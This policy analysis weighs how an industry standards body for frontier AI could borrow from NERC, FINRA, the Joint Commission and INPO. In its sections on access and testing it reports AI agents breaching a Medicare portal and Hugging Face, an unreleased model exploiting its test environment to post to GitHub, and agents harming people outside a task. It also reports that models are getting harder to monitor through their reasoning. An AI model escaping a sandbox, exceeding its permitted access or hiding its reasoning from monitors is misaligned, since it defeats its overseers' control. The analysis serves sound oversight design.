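None of these three bills would give an industry body the power to write binding rules. The two that rely on independent verification organisations come closest to the private model because private bodies would do the testing, but a public official would decide what to do after the tests. All three bills are closer to the proposals from Amodei and ARI than to the Standards Authority on who has the final say.

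### The law and the president's position in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before releasing it. The administration has still delayed or restricted releases through export controls and negotiations with companies. ARI complained in August that the administration was doing this regularly and without publishing its criteria. The September commitments have no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding.

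States have gone further, and by August three had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The best known is California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will influence policy elsewhere. ARI criticizes such laws for requiring companies to publish a plan without requiring the plan to be good.

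Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. Earlier that month he had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes", and at the signing of the joint commitment he praised developers' "self-policing". Since then his task force has told developers to report incidents and has agreed deadlines with them, though under a voluntary accord.

The three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including many Republicans. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

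## Which design features would have to transfer to AI

The table compares six arrangements on the seven questions. The AMA appears twice, once for medical school accreditation and once for Medicare payment.

| Question | NERC | AMA: accreditation | AMA: payment | Joint Commission | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Industry teams, then an industry vote and an independent board | A committee mostly of deans, professors and doctors | Panels dominated by medical societies | Its own staff and board, with Medicare's conditions as a minimum | Its staff and a board with an independent majority | Its staff and a board of members' chief executives |
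| Who approves them? | FERC, in advance | No agency, though one recognises the committee | CMS for values, nobody for codes | CMS, when it approves the accreditor | The SEC, afterwards for minor changes | Nobody |
| Who pays? | Electricity customers, through a levy | The two sponsors and the schools | Users of the codes | Hospitals | Member firms | Member companies |
| Who must obey? | Everyone on its register | Schools whose graduates need licences | Anyone who bills electronically | Hospitals that choose accreditation | Firms that trade for the public | Nobody by law, though every operator belongs |
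| Who inspects? | Six regional entities | Visitors from other schools | Nobody routinely checks the surveys | Its own inspectors, with government rechecks | Its own staff, and the SEC | Its own staff and other plants' engineers |
| Who punishes? | NERC, the regional entities and FERC | The committee, by withdrawing accreditation | Insurers, by refusing claims | The accreditor, or CMS by ending payment | FINRA and the SEC | INPO, by suspension, and the insurer |
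| Who can overrule it? | FERC, then the courts | Arbitrators and courts | CMS for values, nobody for codes | CMS | The SEC, then the courts | Nobody, though the NRC can close a plant |

Eight features matter most in these precedents: compulsory coverage, an agency that can reject rules and order new ones, a levy that companies must pay, voting that no bloc controls, access to information, graduated penalties, checks on the inspectors, and speed. Congress could give an AI body most of these by statute. But NERC's voting system would need to be redesigned, and none of the older bodies has had to revise its standards as quickly as AI would require.

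### Compulsory coverage, and the models it would miss

The grid ran on voluntary rules for 39 years. FirstEnergy broke several of them before the 2003 blackout, and NERC could not penalise it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares NERC with security regimes in industries such as chemicals, health care and payment cards, and rates four ways to protect frontier models from theft and misuse. It ranks standards that Congress makes compulsory highest for expected security, followed by conditions on federal contracts, an industry certificate and self-regulation. It also rates compulsory standards as the most burdensome for companies, and the certificate and self-regulation as the least. These ratings are informed judgements, because the researchers found too little public data to establish which regimes work best.

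A compulsory scheme must define whom it covers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The supervising agency would later replace that figure with a test of what models can do. He would not let the industry's body set the threshold, because established companies could set it to suit themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would also have a government unit, CAISI, set the threshold.

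Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust law, and make federal purchases depend on the body's standards. Mitch and colleagues point out that this approach reaches only developers that want government business, and that strict terms may drive them away. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), accepts a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory scheme. The grid's history supports Bengio's view, because NERC's standards had no set date for becoming mandatory and stayed voluntary until a disaster prompted the change.

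Foreign AI models are harder to bring under American standards than foreign power stations. Canadian authorities recognise NERC's standards partly because the two countries' grids are connected, which gives each a direct interest in how the other runs its grid. A Chinese developer has no such reason to accept American rules. Thomas would require foreign companies to follow the rules without giving them a vote, and would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the standards body had certified it.

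An American company that deploys an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have to show that the model was safe. The agency could test popular models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. A company using a cleared model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that none of this would stop a determined individual.

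The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a rule that kept a dangerous hacking ability out of American products would delay its spread by several months. Software companies could use that time to fix vulnerabilities, but the rule would not remove the danger.

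### An agency that can reject a rule and order a new one

FERC showed the value of this power when it made NERC's target for data-centre standards a legal deadline and sent back the loose exemptions in the winter standard. Between 2013 and 2019 it had the same power but did not order a winter standard, so generators kept relying on advice. No agency has authority over the AMA's code panel, and CMS can only work around codes it dislikes.

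Thomas thinks FERC's powers are incomplete, because it can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the rule itself when NERC's answer is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can amend FINRA's rules. Thomas would give the agency overseeing AI both powers, so that it could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the standards body failed. To stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, written reasons and court review.

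Cato doubts that such limits would last. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After failures by the private regulators, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato expects government control of an AI body with broad powers to grow in the same way, bringing the delays the body was supposed to avoid. It therefore proposes chartering several smaller bodies, each under an agency that understands the danger it covers. One for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum level of testing for all of them.

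Cato's plan would use expertise the government already has. But one model can both write malicious code and explain how to grow a virus, so its developer would answer to several bodies at once. No existing agency is clearly responsible for loss of control over a model. Cato also wants evaluators to compete, and accepts that companies might look for the most lenient one, as hospitals can.

Both plans give CAISI a large role, but it is far smaller than FERC, which supervises NERC, and the SEC, which supervises FINRA. In the mid-2020s, FERC had about 1,500 staff and an annual budget of just over $500 million, while the SEC had more than 4,000 staff and about $2 billion. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI's predecessor, which had at most a few dozen staff. Even if that budget has grown fivefold since, FERC's would still be about ten times as large.

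CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the government planned in October to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, and gives the unit's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Thomas would separate CAISI's model-testing arm from its parent, a standards agency that does not regulate, and build that arm into a full supervisor.

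Thomas does not expect that supervisor to be independent, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the private body's board for protection against political pressure. That may not be enough. The president could not dismiss the members of the medical schools' accreditor, yet they dropped their diversity criteria within weeks of an executive order. Long terms for directors would help less if the agency could withdraw the body's powers without proving a serious failure.

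### A levy that companies cannot withhold

No utility can threaten NERC's budget, but a hospital that resents a harsh inspection can take its fees to another accreditor. An AI body funded equally by three members would depend on each for a third of its income. That is uncomfortably close to the position of an exchange that got 47% of its transaction charges from one firm.

Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to their customers. People using foreign and open-weight models on American machines would then contribute too. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A staff of 200 at that pay would cost $200 million, which a 0.2% levy on $100 billion of computing spending would raise. But some of the largest suppliers, including Google, also build frontier models, so the body would still depend partly on frontier developers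 for its funding.

The Council on Foreign Relations article disagrees with Thomas more deeply, arguing that no AI company's money should influence what counts as safe. The older cases only partly support this worry. NERC backed away from winter rules in 2013 because of its committees and the companies around them, although nobody had threatened its funding. The AMA has a very secure income, yet its valuations still rely on surveys that few doctors answer. Whether companies can withdraw their money, or choose who inspects them, seems to matter more than where the money comes from.

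Still, it would be cheap to pay the people who write the definitions without using industry money. Twenty of Thomas's engineers would cost $20 million a year. A dependable source of funding would be harder to find, because Congress can cut an appropriation and a charity can lose interest.

### Voting with three to six leading companies

NERC's two-thirds rule would work badly if only the leading developers voted. With six companies, any three could block a standard. With three companies, any two could block a standard or pass one designed to hurt the third.

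NERC avoids this by giving votes to other groups, and an AI body would have to decide which groups to include. Plausible segments include suppliers of chips and cloud computing, smaller developers, businesses that use the models, independent testers, and groups that represent the public. Under NERC's weights (one-tenth per voter in each segment, up to 1), a hypothetical electorate might look like this.

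| Segment | Voters | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 6 | 0.6 |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | 8 | 0.8 |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | 10 or more | 1.0 |
| Businesses that use the models | 10 or more | 1.0 |
| Independent testers and researchers | 10 or more | 1.0 |
| Public-interest groups | 10 or more | 1.0 |
| Total | | 5.4 |

If all six leading developers opposed a standard and everyone else supported it, it would pass with 89% of the weighted vote (4.8 ÷ 5.4). If the suppliers also opposed it, it would still pass with 74%. If the business users joined them, support would fall to 56% and the standard would fail. The four commercial segments together would have only 63%, so they could not pass a standard without some support from the testers or the public-interest groups. If there were three leading developers instead of six, their segment's weight would fall to 0.3,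 about 6% of the total.

Although no bloc would formally control the result, a company such as Google could vote as a developer, a supplier and a business user. Segments would also be easy to pack. NERC can check whether a company owns a transmission line, but almost anyone can found a research group, and a developer could fund ten. This would take much less effort than the steel-pipe makers in *Allied Tube* needed to recruit 230 voters. The leading developers might also refuse to lend their engineers to a body that gave them so little say.

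Thomas would have technical staff draft the rules and a board vote on them, instead of putting them to an industry ballot. In April he suggested giving every member a board seat, but he now prefers a few elected industry seats, with independent directors outnumbering them by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If only three companies were voting, elections would do little to dilute their power, because two of them could agree on every candidate.

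He would also require each new independent director to win a majority of both the industry directors and the sitting independent ones. That should produce directors the companies respect, but it lets the industry reject the people meant to oversee it. The Council on Foreign Relations paper would add seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. It expresses doubt that board composition is enough, because public members' interests can change over time.

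In an industry as small as AI, the procedure after a failed vote probably matters more than the voting formula. NERC's board used its special power to finish the third version of the winter standard after the electricity industry had rejected two drafts. An AI body would need that power for every safety rule, including rules that no agency had ordered.

### Access to models, including unreleased ones

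NERC's cybersecurity standards require a utility to report a serious intrusion within an hour of identifying it. AI developers have no comparable federal duty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on their own.

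Outside testers see what developers choose to show them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may be right, and it gave METR more access than most companies give anyone. But readers cannot check the conclusions, and Anthropic could refuse access next time.

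INPO's secrecy is tolerable because the NRC has its own inspectors in every plant. An AI body could adopt the three levels of disclosure in the Council on Foreign Relations proposal: public ratings, detailed findings for the developer alone, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The supervising agency would need to see all three. The proposal would also write access to models into multi-year funding agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its models.

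Employees are another source of information, but they risk dismissal. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they dispute the company's account. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a statute could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell the body and protecting those who do so, as federal law already protects nuclear workers who report hazards.

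Thomas would go further and have each company name safety officers to sit on a joint committee with direct access to the board. NERC has a similar committee of technical experts. Officers who sign off on safety tests might need a licence from the body. The licence would give them professional standing independent of their employer, though the employer could still dismiss them.

These rights would have to cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Hassabis's plan would test a model in the 30 days before release, but by then the company may have used it for months. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. It had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment so it could post the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI stopped using the model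 until it had built new safeguards.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise earlier, during development. Thomas would also require models for internal use to pass safety tests. The nuclear industry is the better comparison here because the NRC regulates a reactor from construction onwards, whereas most product rules begin at the point of sale.

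### Graduated penalties, and whether companies would police one another

A regulator whose only penalty is a ban will seldom use it, which makes any threat to drop the LCME or the Joint Commission less credible. NERC, by contrast, can match a fine to the seriousness of a violation. Mitch and colleagues found that most regimes punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations and give companies a plan and a deadline for fixing the rest.

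Firms can treat small penalties as a running cost. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label a risky firm "restricted". The consulting firm SLCG identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label in the first year, but FINRA applied it to none.

NERC's maximum penalty of about $1.5 million a day would come to $45 million for a model that stayed on the market unlawfully for a month. That is little to a company that has spent billions building it. Delay would hurt more, because a developer can lose its lead in a few weeks. Thomas suggests extra tests for a borderline model and closer monitoring for a repeat offender, both of which take time. He would leave large fines and suspensions mainly to the agency. Cato would let a private body recommend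 repairs or issue a provisional certificate, but would either keep all sanctions with the government or delay them until an agency had reviewed them.

Penalties matter less when companies have their own reasons to restrain a careless competitor, as utilities and reactor owners do. AI companies have weaker reasons. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, but both restrictions ended within weeks. An AI company can also win customers from a competitor in trouble, which most nuclear operators could not do.

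Thomas expects this rivalry to help, because some company will always gain from having a given rule strictly enforced. But the same motive can corrupt enforcement. In the 1990s the stock dealers' regulator pursued small firms that its leading members disliked and ignored those firms' complaints. Mitch and colleagues found that industries created their own regimes when one weak member could damage the whole system, as on the electricity grid or in card payments. The government usually took charge when outsiders would suffer most. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would mainly harm outsiders, so peer pressure alone would be a poor defence.

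### Rechecking the inspectors, and measuring safety

CMS knows how much hospital accreditors miss because it sent state teams to reinspect hospitals. By contrast, Mitch and colleagues report that the Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found many without basic protections. Some of the scanning tools that card companies relied on also failed to detect known weaknesses, so insecure businesses received certificates.

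A government AI agency could retest models after private auditors had passed them, but it would have few cases to learn from. State teams found that the Joint Commission had missed serious faults at 123 of 500 hospitals, which puts the true rate between about 21% and 29%. If the AI agency rechecked ten audits and found that four had missed serious faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The agency would need to recheck almost every audit, or give auditors models with deliberately hidden faults and count how many of the faults the auditors found.

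Testers also need supervision because their work can do harm. During a hacking test at AISI, AI agents with internet access acted against real people outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. AISI published an account of its own failure, but an auditor with commercial clients might not do so unless the law required it.

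Rechecking helps only if both inspectors can recognise a fault. A grid engineer can measure voltage, but no instrument measures whether an AI agent will behave well on an unfamiliar task. Developers therefore use other AI systems to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling, when asked to, what their reasoning shows. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

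Because the science is weak, the Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and describing early results as provisional. Certifying procedures carries the same risk as NERC's first winter standard, which a plant could meet with a written plan and still freeze.

### Speed

On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are largely software work. The growth during a delay of *t* months is then

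Growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, the longest test period in Hassabis's plan | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months, a quarterly update | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 8 months, from approval of the data-centre project to filing | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| 24 months, a two-year drafting cycle | 6.7 | 102 times |

If a body took two years to write a standard, the length of tasks that models can handle would therefore grow about a hundredfold in that time. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would reach 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time human work.

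The trend may not continue, and the measure has flaws. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would mean growth of about 67 to 170 times over two years, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A hundredfold increase in task length also doesn't mean a hundredfold increase in ability or danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold gain in that range meant much less improvement in ability than a tenfold gain above it.

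In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that real work is messier than the tests. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. But even if horizons doubled only every eight months, they would grow eightfold in two years, and a standard that named particular tests or scores would be badly out of date.

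Advocates can reply that a good standard sets an outcome and lets the tests change. A rule that no model may give a novice serious help with a biological weapon would still apply as models improved. The body could replace the tests for it every quarter, and horizons would less than double in that time. NERC's winter standard is somewhat similar, since it sets a formula for each plant's coldest temperature and lets the plant choose the insulation. Mitch and colleagues agree that outcome standards adapt better to new threats, but they warn that companies get more discretion and inspectors need more skill to judge what the companies have done. Flexible wording also doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a standard current. The chemical industry had outcome standards, but the government did not review the accompanying cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years.

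Quarterly updates also need a supply of new tests. METR had just expanded its set of tasks when its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. If the tasks had to lengthen as fast as horizons do, that bill would grow about tenfold a year. AI cannot yet take over the design work. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

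An industry levy could pay for quarterly test updates for a year or two, and some safety tests don't need people to attempt them first. For example, a test for help with biological weapons might compare a model's answers with an expert's list of the hard steps. The outcome-based approach therefore looks workable for dangers that experts can describe in advance. It is much weaker for loss of control, because there is no settled test to update.

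Someone would also have to approve each change to the tests. A new test can determine which company may release its model, so courts might treat it as a rule that needs an agency's consent. Cato proposes setting deadlines for agency review in the statute and reserving the slowest procedures for decisions to block a model. An agency could approve the outcome and the method of testing once, then have perhaps two weeks to reject each new test. FERC, which has about 1,500 staff but also regulates much else, took two to five months to review each of the main winter standards. CAISI would have to judge harder material in a fraction of that time, or let tests through without reading them properly.
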